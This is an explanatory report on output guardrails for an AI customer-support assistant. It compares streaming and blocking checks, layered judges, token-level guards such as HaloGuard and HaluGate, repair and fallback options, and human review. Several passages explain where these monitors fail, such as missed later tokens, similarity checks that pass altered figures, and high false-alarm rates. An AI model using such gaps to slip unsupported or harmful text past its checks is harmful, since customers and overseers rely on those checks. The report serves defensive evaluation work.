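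By default, OpenAI's guardrail software holds an answer until the checks finish, according to *Streaming vs Blocking*, a page in its manual. The page recommends streaming the answer during the checks only for low-risk uses where speed matters, and warns that bad content "may briefly appear".

Amazon's service checks answers in pieces by default, scanning each piece before sending it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends pieces of 200 to 256 tokens for hallucination checks, because smaller ones provide less context. Each check also includes about 50 tokens of earlier text to catch problems that run across two pieces. Checking in pieces saves time only on answers too long to fit in one piece. The shop's refund replies have only about 30 tokens, so its customers would wait as long as if the shop held the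 whole answer.

NVIDIA's software also has a setting that sends every token to the user immediately and checks the text afterwards. NVIDIA warns that the user may already have received objectionable text when a check fails, and leaves the developer to handle that. The 0.55 seconds above comes from this setting, so a product that checks each piece before showing it would be slower.

Amazon's fast mode similarly blocks only the text that comes after the faulty passage. It can't mask personal information, presumably because the software can't hide a phone number it has already sent. When Microsoft (2023) introduced such a mode, only approved customers could use it.

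The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has withdrawn whole passages. Fortune (2025) reported that when someone asked about the Tiananmen Square massacre, the chatbot began to type out an answer, then deleted it and showed a fixed apology. In a test by the broadcaster DW, an answer about Taiwan disappeared seconds after DeepSeek generated it. This was political censorship, not a quality check, but it shows that withdrawing text does little to hide it, since DW could still quote the deleted answer.

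The same would happen with the refund. Suppose the model takes 0.6 seconds to write "You can get a full refund within 90 days of ordering", and a judge model takes another 1.5 seconds to reject it. By then, a customer who reads four words a second will have read as far as "90".

### Why a check often has to wait for the end of a sentence

Suppose a draft reply about a 45-day-old order begins "You can get a full refund". This looks false, but the sentence might continue "only within 30 days, so I can offer you half the price". A check that stopped the draft after six words would block a correct answer. If the check waits and the sentence ends with "within 90 days", a customer reading the reply as it is written will already have seen the false promise.

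*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) focuses on names because they are easier to check than claims. A name has clear boundaries, so a detector can judge it as soon as it appears, but the system must wait for a complete sentence to judge a claim. If the assistant writes that the shirt's brand started in Milan, the detector can check "Milan" right away.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures how many tokens of a false passage a model generates before a detector flags it. It treats this as a quality-control problem, in which an inspector wants to notice a faulty machine quickly but seldom stop a working one. The paper cites earlier evidence that the first token of a false passage is much easier to detect than the rest, with an AUROC near 0.8 for the first token and about 0.5, or chance, for later ones. This makes sense because once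 the model has written a false "90", "days" is the natural continuation and gives no further warning. A detector that misses the first false token may therefore miss the whole passage.

Frequent checking also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags one good token in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will stop about 10% of good 100-token answers and 39% of good 500-token answers.

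Some warning signs do appear early. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's hidden states. On exam questions that need several steps of reasoning, its AUROC was only 4.9 points higher with the complete answer than with the first 5% of it. The detector predicts whether the answer as a whole will be wrong, so the shop could use it to hold a risky answer for a closer look, but not to identify which sentence to remove.

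A relevance check may need the whole answer. Amazon's grounding check counts an answer as relevant if any part of it is relevant, so AWS warns that a product that streams its answers may show a user an entire answer before finding that it is irrelevant.

### The delay and cost of layered checks

If the shop holds its answers, it can shorten the wait by running a cheap check on every answer and a judge model only on the ones that the cheap check doesn't clear. If the cheap check takes $t_1$, the judge takes $t_2$, and a share $q$ of the answers goes on to the judge, the average added wait is

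$$t_1 + q\,t_2$$

If a 20-millisecond check clears 90% of answers and a judge that takes 1.5 seconds runs on the rest, checking takes an average of 20 + 0.1 · 1,500 = 170 milliseconds per answer.

The 170-millisecond delay is an average of two very different waits. Nine in ten answers are delayed by 20 milliseconds, which customers won't notice, and the tenth is delayed by 1.52 seconds. Over a conversation with five answers, about 41% of customers will have at least one slow reply, which a company will miss if it looks only at its average delay.

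The cost depends even more on the share of cases that reach the judge. Meta (2026) describes a layered system for classifying data, in which fixed rules settle about 85% of cases within milliseconds and a language model handles the rest at roughly 400 times the cost. If the rules cost one unit per case and run on every case, the average cost is 1 + 0.15 · 400 = 61 units, compared with 400 if the model handled everything. Reducing the model's share from 15% to 10% would cut the average by about a third.

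Layering checks can also let more errors through. If the first check sends 95% of the faulty answers to the judge and the judge stops 80% of those, the system stops only 76% of all faulty answers, fewer than the judge would stop alone. A developer should therefore set the first check to send anything doubtful to the judge, because a false alarm only adds time, while a faulty answer that the first check misses reaches the customer.

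The American delivery company DoorDash followed this principle in a system that screens chat messages between its customers and delivery workers for abuse. Pereira (2025) explains in *SafeChat* that the first filter had such a low threshold that it cleared only about 90% of messages, although nearly all of them were harmless. After several months, DoorDash used about 10 million results to train its own model, which now handles 99.8% of messages on its own. Most take under 300 milliseconds, but a flagged message can take up to three seconds. Because people write these messages, the figures aren't evidence of how well layered checks judge AI answers, but they show that such delays are workable in a live chat.

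### DoorDash's support assistant

DoorDash had already built a layered check for the AI assistant that answers delivery workers' questions. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*, explain that the assistant finds relevant help articles and writes its answers from them. The company first tried a more sophisticated checking model, but dropped it because it was slow and used too many tokens. The replacement works as follows:

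1. Software moves along the article and measures how similar each stretch is to the answer.
2. If the answer closely matches part of the article, the worker gets it.
3. Otherwise, a judge model receives the answer, the articles and the conversation. It decides whether the answer is grounded, fits the conversation and complies with company policy.
4. If the judge rejects the answer, the system can write and check a new one, or pass the worker to a human agent.

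Jia and colleagues credit this check with reducing hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. They don't give the original rates, the number of answers they examined or how they counted hallucinations. In 100,000 answers, a 90% reduction would leave 1,000 hallucinations if the original rate was 10%, but 100 if it was 1%.

The missing false alarm rate matters just as much. A check that blocked 90% of answers at random would also stop 90% of hallucinations from reaching workers. DoorDash's check surely does better, since the company says it kept a high level of automation, but the post doesn't show how much better.

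The similarity comparison can also pass a false answer before it reaches the judge. Suppose a help article reads: "If the restaurant is closed, wait ten minutes, mark the order as closed in the app, and you will get half pay." If the assistant copies this sentence but changes "ten" to "forty", 21 of the 22 words still match, so the answer would probably pass without going to the judge. A correct answer in the assistant's own words, such as "Give it ten minutes, then report the closure and we'll pay you half", would look less similar and might be sent to the judge. Adding a fixed rule that compares the numbers in the answer with those in the article would catch the changed number at little cost.

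*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) shows that similarity can be a poor way to separate true answers from false ones. On 300 answers from RAGTruth, the benchmark of natural errors, a score that combined similarity with an entailment model caught about 95% of the faulty answers only by also flagging 88% of the sound ones. On HaluEval, similarity alone caught about the same share of faulty answers but flagged every sound one. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, caught 67% of HaluEval's faulty answers and wrongly flagged 7% of the sound ones.

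If the shop's first layer were as weak as it was on RAGTruth, it would have to send 88% of sound answers to the judge. The average wait would rise from 170 milliseconds to about 1.3 seconds, so the layer would save very little time. DoorDash's comparison may work better, because support answers often stay close to the wording of a short article.

DoorDash's later work puts more effort into preventing faulty drafts. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model simulates customers, based on past conversations, and a judge model checks for hallucinations. The team can run more than 200 simulated conversations in under five minutes. It found that the chatbot was missing important information in raw logs and events, so it replaced them with a structured summary of the case.

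This change reduced hallucinations in the simulations by 90%, and Warne and colleagues write that real conversations showed the same result. They again give no starting rate. Their method is more convincing than the 2024 figures, though, because they calibrate the judge against human labels, test changes on part of the live traffic and keep measuring afterwards. Improving the draft also avoids the delay that an output check adds for the customer. Warne and colleagues don't mention whether the two-layer check is still running.

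### Checking every token with HaloGuard 2.0

A check can also run once for every token that the model writes. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes one that Astroware AI has released. The check looks for harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon. It has no access to a shop's documents, so it would pass the 90-day refund, and even a rude reply.

The guard is a small model with 0.8 billion parameters. It reads the user's message and then the answer as it appears, and after each token $t$ it gives a probability $p_t$ that the text so far is unsafe. It raises the alarm if

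$$p_t \ge 0.975 \quad\text{or}\quad (p_{t-1} \ge 0.70 \text{ and } p_t \ge 0.70)$$

For example, with the sequence 0.10, 0.72, 0.40, 0.75, 0.81, the single 0.72 has no effect, but the guard stops the answer at the fifth token. One very high score is enough to stop the answer because some harmful answers are very short.

The beginning of an answer is often ambiguous here too. In an example from Lenin and colleagues, a sentence that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or usable instructions. The first version of their guard largely avoided this problem by judging the question rather than the answer. They tested it on 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair replied to the same prompt, but one was safe and the other became harmful partway through. In 13.9% of pairs, the guard stopped the harmful answer and let the safe one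 through. On harmful answers, it typically raised a flag 40 tokens before anything harmful appeared.

They corrected this with further training on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. The released guard has an average F1 of 83.6 on six public benchmarks. Across all 12,347 benchmark answers, it wrongly stopped 14.3% of the safe ones and missed 19.5% of the harmful ones. The false alarm rate on ordinary customer questions is probably much lower, because these benchmarks contain many safe answers about dangerous subjects.

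The F1 score may be somewhat too high because Lenin and colleagues used the guard's mistakes on the same six benchmarks to decide what new training examples to create. They removed near-copies of the test answers, and the score was still 83.3 when they chose the alarm thresholds on half of the data and tested on the other half. But the new training examples already targeted weaknesses found in both halves.

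At each of three sizes, the Qwen3Guard version that judges each token as it is generated had an average F1 score 2.5 to 3.1 points lower than the version that reads the complete answer. That is a fairly small loss for a product that needs to stream its answers.

HaloGuard's advertised speed is 0.37 milliseconds per token for each conversation when one high-end chip handles 64 conversations at once. That figure is the 23.7 milliseconds each step takes, divided by 64. Each step processes one token from every conversation, so a token actually takes 23.7 milliseconds to check, and the guard can keep up with a model that writes about 42 tokens a second. If the model writes 50 a second, the guard will be more than a second behind by the end of a 300-token answer.

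Even a fast guard reacts only after the harmful text has begun, so for the most serious risks, Lenin and colleagues advise developers to hold back a short buffer of text. If the buffer is 20 tokens and the model writes 40 tokens a second, the user would wait an extra half second at the start and then see the text flow normally.

### Checking only some requests with HaluGate

HaluGate, part of the open-source vLLM project, reduces the work by deciding which answers need a factual check at all. As vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* explains, a small classifier first examines the user's request, then sends the answer along one of these routes:

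| Request | Added delay | Treatment of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't ask for facts, such as a request for a poem | About 12 ms | No factual check |
| Asks for facts, but the system has nothing to compare the answer with | About 12 ms | A label marks it as unverified |
| Asks for facts, and a database or other tool has supplied some | 76 to 162 ms | Full check |

In the full check, a token-level detector marks the words that the supplied facts don't support, and an entailment model then examines each marked passage. In vLLM's example, a tool returns the facts that the Eiffel Tower was built between 1887 and 1889 and is 330 metres tall. The model's answer gives the date as 1950 and the height as 500 metres. The detector marks both false figures, and the entailment model labels them as contradictions. If the entailment model finds that the facts support a marked passage, the system removes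 the mark.

The check is faster than a judge model. Using GPT-4 as the judge takes two to five seconds and costs one to three cents per answer, by vLLM's estimate. At a million answers a month, that would be $10,000 to $30,000, although newer judges may well be cheaper.

The quoted delay applies only to short documents. vLLM reports that the detector alone takes about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens of source text and 365 for 16,000. It also claims that skipping the 35% of requests that don't ask for facts makes the system 72.2% more efficient. Skipping them should save only about 35% of the checking work, unless they come with unusually long documents, and vLLM's post doesn't explain the difference.

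Accuracy is a more serious problem. The detector alone has an F1 of 59%. It misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its alarms are false. The entailment model can cancel false alarms, but it checks only the passages that the detector flags, so the full system must also miss nearly half. vLLM nevertheless promises that HaluGate will catch such errors "before your users do", and gives no accuracy figure for the full system.

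The opening classifier can cause more errors to be missed. It was right 96.4% of the time in vLLM's test, but some requests are hard to classify. If a customer asks the shop to "write a funny message to my sister about when I can return this shirt", the classifier might label this as creative writing and let an invented refund period through. The shop would do better to check every answer that mentions money or dates, whatever the customer asked for.

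### How strong is the companies' evidence?

Most company reports on these checks contain too little detail. More detailed reports could be very informative, because companies run the checks on real conversations, which researchers can seldom do.

The British bank NatWest has described an AI agent that asks questions of customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments, and directs each case to the right team. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the agent's output checks on customer messages paired with "good" and "bad" replies. The checks identified hallucinated content with over 95% accuracy. The paper's conclusion gives 96 to 98% for the guardrails, a figure that seems to combine input and output checks.

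The paper doesn't report how many replies the test contained, what share were bad, or the output checks' miss and false alarm rates. Suppose the checks misjudge 5% of good replies and 5% of bad ones, and 2% of the agent's real drafts contain a hallucination. Out of 10,000 drafts, the checks would stop 190 of the 200 with hallucinations and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones, so 72% of the stopped drafts would be sound. The test's "bad" replies may also have been easier to recognise than natural errors, as HaluEval's were.

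Atreya and colleagues are more open about how well their automatic judge works. Its ratings matched those of the bank's experts 79 to 92% of the time for qualities such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time for empathy and customer frustration. Those qualities are important when customers have just lost money to a scammer, and the researchers sensibly suggest that humans may need to review emotionally sensitive cases. They call the agent "deployed", but their results come from simulated customers, expert testers and prepared test messages. The results are useful evidence that the bank tested the agent seriously before relying on it, but they tell us little about how often its output checks will be right.

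Airbnb has disclosed even less about accuracy. QCon San Francisco's *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026), the summary of a conference talk on November 16, describes classifiers that look for harmful content and manipulation in both the user's messages and the agent's drafts. It mentions no check for factual accuracy and gives no error rates. It also describes a sound way to test a check, the shadow run, in which the check runs on real conversations and logs its results without blocking anything. One such run showed that a planned configuration would have blocked too many legitimate user messages.

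The evidence for HaloGuard is the strongest among these systems, although it concerns harm and comes from benchmarks. Its developers report misses and false alarms separately for each benchmark and have published the model so that others can repeat the tests. DoorDash's percentages come from a live service but can't be converted into error rates. Airbnb's summary is evidence of good practice only.

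A shop could produce better evidence without a large research team. Suppose it runs its check on 10,000 answers without blocking any, and the check would have stopped 600 of them. Staff read all 600 and find 180 faulty and 420 sound. They also read a random 1,000 of the 9,400 answers that passed and find 5 faulty ones, which suggests the check missed about 47 in total. The check's precision is 30%, its recall is about 79%, and it would have stopped about 4% of sound answers.

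The recall is the least certain of these figures because it depends on just five errors. Allowing only for chance, the true value could be anywhere from about 62% to 92%, so the shop would need to read several thousand more of the answers that passed to state it with much confidence.

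## What should happen to an answer that fails a check?

The shop can withhold a failed answer, try to repair it, send it with a warning or pass the conversation to staff. The right choice depends partly on the fault and partly on how often the check is wrong, because when faults are rare, most of the answers it stops may be sound.

In the earlier example, the draft answer was "You ordered the shirt 45 days ago, so you can get half your money back. It will reach your card within five working days." The first two claims are right, but the shop's documents don't support the third.

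| Option | What the customer gets | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Send a fixed message | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | The customer doesn't learn about the half refund, which was correct. |
| Generate again | A new draft, if it passes the check | The new draft repeats the error in words that the check misses. |
| Delete the claim | Only the half refund | In another answer, the deleted claim might be a deadline the customer needs. |
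| Replace it with source text | The half refund and the closest sentence in the shop's documents | The closest sentence may be about delivery times. |
| Rewrite it | "The money will reach your card soon." | "Soon" may be unsupported too. |
| Add a warning | The whole draft, with a note that it may contain errors | The customer counts on having the money by Friday anyway. |
| Pass it to a person | A reply from a member of staff | The customer waits, and the person may approve the error. |

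A system can use several of these options in turn. DoorDash's system, for example, writes a new answer or transfers the worker to a human agent.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a claim

In August 2026, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat of Leiden University compared the repairs in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They ran a hallucination detector on the 2,700 test answers of the RAGTruth benchmark, and it flagged 916. Software split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims. A second model, the verifier, then scored how likely the source was to support each claim, and the system tried to repair the 3,014 claims that scored below 0.50.

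It did this in three ways:

- Deletion removes the claim.
- Replacement substitutes the piece of source text that overlaps most with the claim. If the substitute fails a further check, the system deletes the claim.
- Rewriting has a small language model reword the claim. If the new wording fails the check, the system tries replacement, then deletion.

The further check looks for numbers, dates and names that aren't in the source, and runs the verifier again.

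One answer about a news story contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removed the prison term along with the date. Replacing it produced "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting it produced "She could face 15 years in prison", so both of these methods kept the supported part.

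Replacement can also go badly wrong when the new sentence is grounded but unrelated to the original claim. In one case, the system replaced a claim that a restaurant's ambiance was "classy and casual" with a complaint that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming".

Three judge models from different families then looked for unsupported content in the answers before and after repair. The last three rows show how far the share of answers judged faulty fell, in percentage points:

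| | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text kept | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
| Fall according to Qwen | 39.2 | 31.7 | 28.4 |
| Fall according to Llama | 26.1 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| Fall according to Gemma | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, though the difference between replacement and rewriting in Llama's judgments could be due to chance. But deletion helped nine times as much by Qwen's judgments as by Gemma's, and Gemma judged more than 94% of the answers faulty whatever the system had done to them. Human annotators had marked 176 of the 916 flagged answers as clean, but before any repair Qwen judged 74.4% of these faulty, Llama 78.4% and Gemma 97.7%.

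The order is therefore more reliable than any of the percentages, but it doesn't show that deletion is best for users. A shorter answer gives a judge less to object to, and an empty one would get a perfect score. Mulakkayala and colleagues make much the same point, but they didn't measure whether the repaired answers were still useful.

The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers. When it used deletion, it removed an average of 2.7 claims from each clean answer it edited. The verifier was the main cause. Where the researchers could compare its verdicts with the annotators' marks, only 40% of the claims it flagged overlapped with a passage marked as unsupported. Some of the edits may have removed errors that the annotators had missed, but it is impossible to tell from the data how many.

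Wrongly deleting a claim is worse than it looks, because the reader can't tell that anything is missing. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, points out that a lawyer can check an invented citation against the record, but nothing in a text shows what has been left out. If the check wrongly deletes "You need to post the shirt back by Friday", the answer still seems complete, and the customer misses the deadline. The shop would do better to withhold the whole answer when the failed claim is a condition or a deadline.

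### When most of the stopped answers are sound

The Leiden detector caught 78.5% of the faulty answers and flagged 10% of the sound ones. On RAGTruth, where 34.9% of answers are faulty, this gave a precision of 80.8%. In general, if a share $b$ of answers are faulty and the check stops a share $r$ of the faulty answers and $f$ of the sound ones,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

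Suppose the shop uses this detector on 10,000 answers and only 2% are faulty:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 157 | 980 | 1,137 |
| Passed | 43 | 8,820 | 8,863 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision falls to 14%. The detector is as good as before, but for every faulty answer there are now 49 sound ones that it could wrongly flag. Even these figures may overstate its performance, because Mulakkayala and colleagues used the best of five training runs, one of which had produced nothing usable.

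If the shop replaces every stopped answer with an apology, 980 customers lose a correct answer so that 157 don't get a wrong one. Having staff read every stopped answer, at two minutes each, would take about 38 hours.

A slower, more accurate check on the 1,137 stopped answers could reduce false alarms. If it clears 90% of the sound answers and confirms 90% of the faulty ones, about 98 sound and 141 faulty answers remain stopped, and precision rises to 59%. The shop would release 16 more faulty answers but have 882 fewer false alarms.

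### Setting the threshold from the costs

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. The rule for when a model should decline to answer also applies here. If a miss costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, the shop should stop any answer whose chance of being faulty is above $C_f/(C_f + C_m)$. If a false promise costs the shop £20 and a needless transfer to staff costs £2, the threshold is 2/22, or about 9%.

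A check's score, like a model's own confidence, can be far from the true probability. When the Leiden verifier gave a claim less than a 10% chance of being supported, people had marked it as unsupported only 46% of the time. The shop should therefore try several thresholds on answers that staff have already marked, count the mistakes at each threshold and add up the cost.

The Leiden detector gives only a yes or a no, so there is no threshold to adjust, but the verifier's scores show how the method works. This table covers the 6,921 claims that the researchers could match to the human marks. The verifier flags any claim that scores below the threshold, and the last three columns count a false alarm as one unit of cost:

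| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 1,206 | 1,206 | 12,060 | 24,120 |
| 0.10 | 1,098 | 254 | 1,352 | 3,638 | 6,178 |
| 0.50 | 1,549 | 171 | 1,720 | 3,259 | 4,969 |
| 0.90 | 2,217 | 108 | 2,325 | 3,297 | 4,377 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, having no check is better than using any of these thresholds. The best of them is 0.50 when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.90 when it is twenty times as bad.

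The best threshold also changes with the error rate. If unsupported claims were half as common and each miss still counted as a loss of ten units, a threshold of 0.10 would produce a lower total loss than 0.50. A company that improves its model should therefore recalculate the threshold.

The fallback determines how much harm a false alarm does. When a check wrongly rejects an answer, the customer loses very little if a correct second draft arrives a moment later, but may take their business elsewhere if they get only an apology. It therefore makes sense to choose the fallback before setting the check's threshold.

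### Generating another answer

Trying again is attractive because most drafts are sound. Suppose 5% of the shop's drafts are faulty, the errors are independent, and the shop uses the Leiden detector. Out of 10,000 drafts, 500 are faulty and about 108 of those pass. Of the 9,500 sound drafts, 8,550 pass. The share of passing answers that are faulty is

$$\frac{0.05 \cdot 0.215}{0.05 \cdot 0.215 + 0.95 \cdot 0.90} \approx 1.2\%$$

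A second or third draft has the same odds, so the share stays at 1.2% however many times the system tries. Regeneration does reduce the number of customers who get no answer. The check stops 13.4% of first drafts, but it would stop three drafts in a row for only about 0.2% of customers.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this limit with models that wrote programs until one passed a set of tests. More attempts couldn't reduce the chance that a wrong program would pass. When the researchers assigned a penalty to wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. One reason is that tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related distinction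 between repeating a check on one answer, which can make the check more reliable, and drawing new answers, which is only a search.

The 1.2% also depends on the errors being independent, and a model often repeats the same error on the same question. At the other extreme, 5% of questions might always produce a faulty draft and the rest never. If the check judges each new wording afresh, the share of customers who receive a faulty answer depends on the number of attempts:

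| Maximum attempts | Errors independent | The same questions always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 4.6% |

In the last column, each attempt gives the check another chance to miss the same error, and after ten attempts it has stopped hardly any errors. If the check gives the same result for every wording, the extra attempts waste time but do no harm.

Real models are between these extremes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and counted the error as repeated if all 15 meant the same as the original. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than small ones, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. So as models improve, repeated errors are likely to make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

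Different models tend to repeat different errors. On the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The shop could therefore ask a different model for the second draft, although that model may make its own mistakes. If the second draft fails too, the question is probably hard, and transferring it to staff would be safer than a third attempt.

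### How people respond to refusals

A fixed message is the safest fallback for accuracy, but users dislike it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, with answers that appeared to come from an AI system. Some answers were true and some false, and most participants also saw two or four refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

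People were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals. They rated false answers as less accurate than true ones, by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but still preferred them to "I am unable to answer that question." Refusals also didn't lead people to rate the system's other answers as more accurate.

A short explanation helped when refusals were rare. Among people who saw two refusals, satisfaction with them rose from 1.23 to 1.91 when the system added that it couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. Among people who saw four, it rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. An explanation therefore doesn't make up for a check that raises many false alarms.

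The participants had nothing at stake, but someone who had planned around a refund that never came might well prefer the refusal in hindsight. The refusals in the experiment also offered no other help, whereas a shop can link to its returns page or offer a transfer. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), earlier studies found that people find brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that inform them or direct them elsewhere.

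When an answer fails a suitability check, the system can often give a safer one instead of refusing. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes a range of responses from flat refusal to full compliance. Partial compliance, in the middle of that range, gives general information without specific guidance or an open refusal. For the 15-year-old who asks how to lose weight, general advice about regular meals would be a good reply of this kind. Partial compliance would be a poor way to handle a refund request, because a customer who gets general remarks about returns may not realise that the assistant has avoided the question.

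### Do warnings work?

As one possible fallback, AWS suggests putting a disclaimer before a doubtful answer. Nahar and colleagues cite experiments in which warnings helped people recognise false answers as less accurate, and in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in a model and less reliant on it.

Relying less on an answer helps only when the answer is wrong. If the shop put a warning on every answer the Leiden detector flagged in the 2% example, 980 of the 1,137 warnings would be on sound answers. Customers would probably learn to ignore the warnings, as a teenager might learn to ignore a helpline number under every reply.

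Showing the source may be more useful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones, while explanations supporting an answer increased reliance on both. A link to the refund policy lets the customer check the 90-day figure, but a fluent paragraph defending that figure could make the error more convincing.

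A warning suits an answer that is useful even if uncertain and that the user can easily check, such as the year a brand was founded. For a refund, the shop should look up the correct figure in its own policy instead of sending an uncertain one with a warning.

### Passing the answer to a person

When a failed answer goes to staff, a staff member can either take over the conversation and write the reply, or read the model's draft and approve or correct it. Reviewing a draft seems quicker, but the draft influences the person who reads it.

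The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, measured this bias in 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

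Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task closer to the shop's. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. How many errors people caught depended on the kind of error:

| Error in the suggestion | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped figure | 82% |
| Right table, but the wrong year or category | about 77% |
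| Figure that broke one of the written rules | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen. A reviewer at the shop might likewise notice a mistyped refund but miss that the ordinary refund rule doesn't apply to clearance items. Of the 157 faulty drafts stopped in the 2% example, reviewers would release 28 if they caught 82% of them and 108 if they caught 31%. Trained staff who know the policy should do better than people hired online for a few minutes.

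People who were favourable to AI missed more errors, and the chance of a bonus for accuracy made no real difference. When participants had to type the correct figure after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The shop should still avoid making rejection more work than approval, because a missed false promise is likely to harm it more than an unnecessary correction.

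People also find errors more easily when something visibly goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes introduced errors with no visible sign. Participants were often confident when they missed these errors, but they readily identified faulty code when it visibly failed a check. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said they examined the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. A reviewer who sees six sound drafts for every faulty one could stop checking too.

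Some evidence on human review is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work, and the other studies with this design found much weaker bias. According to the review *For the record*, human editing reduced clinically significant errors in medical notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The review also warns that omissions are harder to spot. A reviewer is therefore unlikely to notice that an earlier step deleted the return deadline.

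Professionals don't always accept AI drafts, but a rejection doesn't prove that the draft was wrong. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health workers at a large health system in New York City used only 19.4% of the replies that AI had drafted for their patients. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) analysed suggestions that support staff had rejected or changed. The model was wrong in 43.2% of cases, but in 37.2% its suggestion was acceptable and staff preferred, for example, a softer or shorter message.

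Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors that concluded doctors may spend more time correcting AI drafts than they would need to write the replies themselves. For a short refund message, the shop may lose nothing by giving staff only the customer's question and the policy, so that they can't approve the AI draft without checking it properly.

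The amount of human review a system needs depends on how well it identifies the cases that require it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%, presumably because the second was better at identifying its doubtful cases. An organization that compared only their accuracy would miss that the first needs about a third more staff time.

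Automation bias can also distort the shop's measurements of its check. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts, some of them with a model's suggestions in view. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but their labels moved towards the model's. Grading the model against those labels raised its F1 score by as much as 0.56 on some categories. Staff who mark answers to test the check should therefore do so before they see its result.

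## What can a company promise about its checks, and who answers for what they miss?

The shop can promise that every refund figure in its messages comes from its order system, if its software can't send any other figure. The shop can promise a measured error rate for everything else the assistant writes. It can't promise a check that stops every false statement and passes every true one, because such a check may not exist for some kinds of statement. If a false promise does reach a customer, the shop will probably be responsible for it.

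### Why some policies have no perfect check

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves exactly when a perfect check is possible, meaning one that stops every forbidden answer and passes every permitted one. The paper defines a policy as a set of forbidden answers. For a model that can produce any finite string of characters, a perfect check exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm can determine, for any string, whether the policy forbids it.

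One direction is easy, because an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the check. For the other direction, suppose someone has a perfect check. They can turn it into an algorithm for the policy:

1. Take any string, such as "2 + 2 = 5".
2. Run the model on every possible question with every possible series of random choices, in a fixed order, until it produces that string. The search always ends, because the model can produce any string.
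3. Give the check that question and the string.
4. If the check stops the string, the policy forbids it. If the check passes it, the policy permits it.

The proof holds as long as the search eventually ends, even though it could take longer than the age of the universe. So if no algorithm can decide the policy, nobody can have a perfect check.

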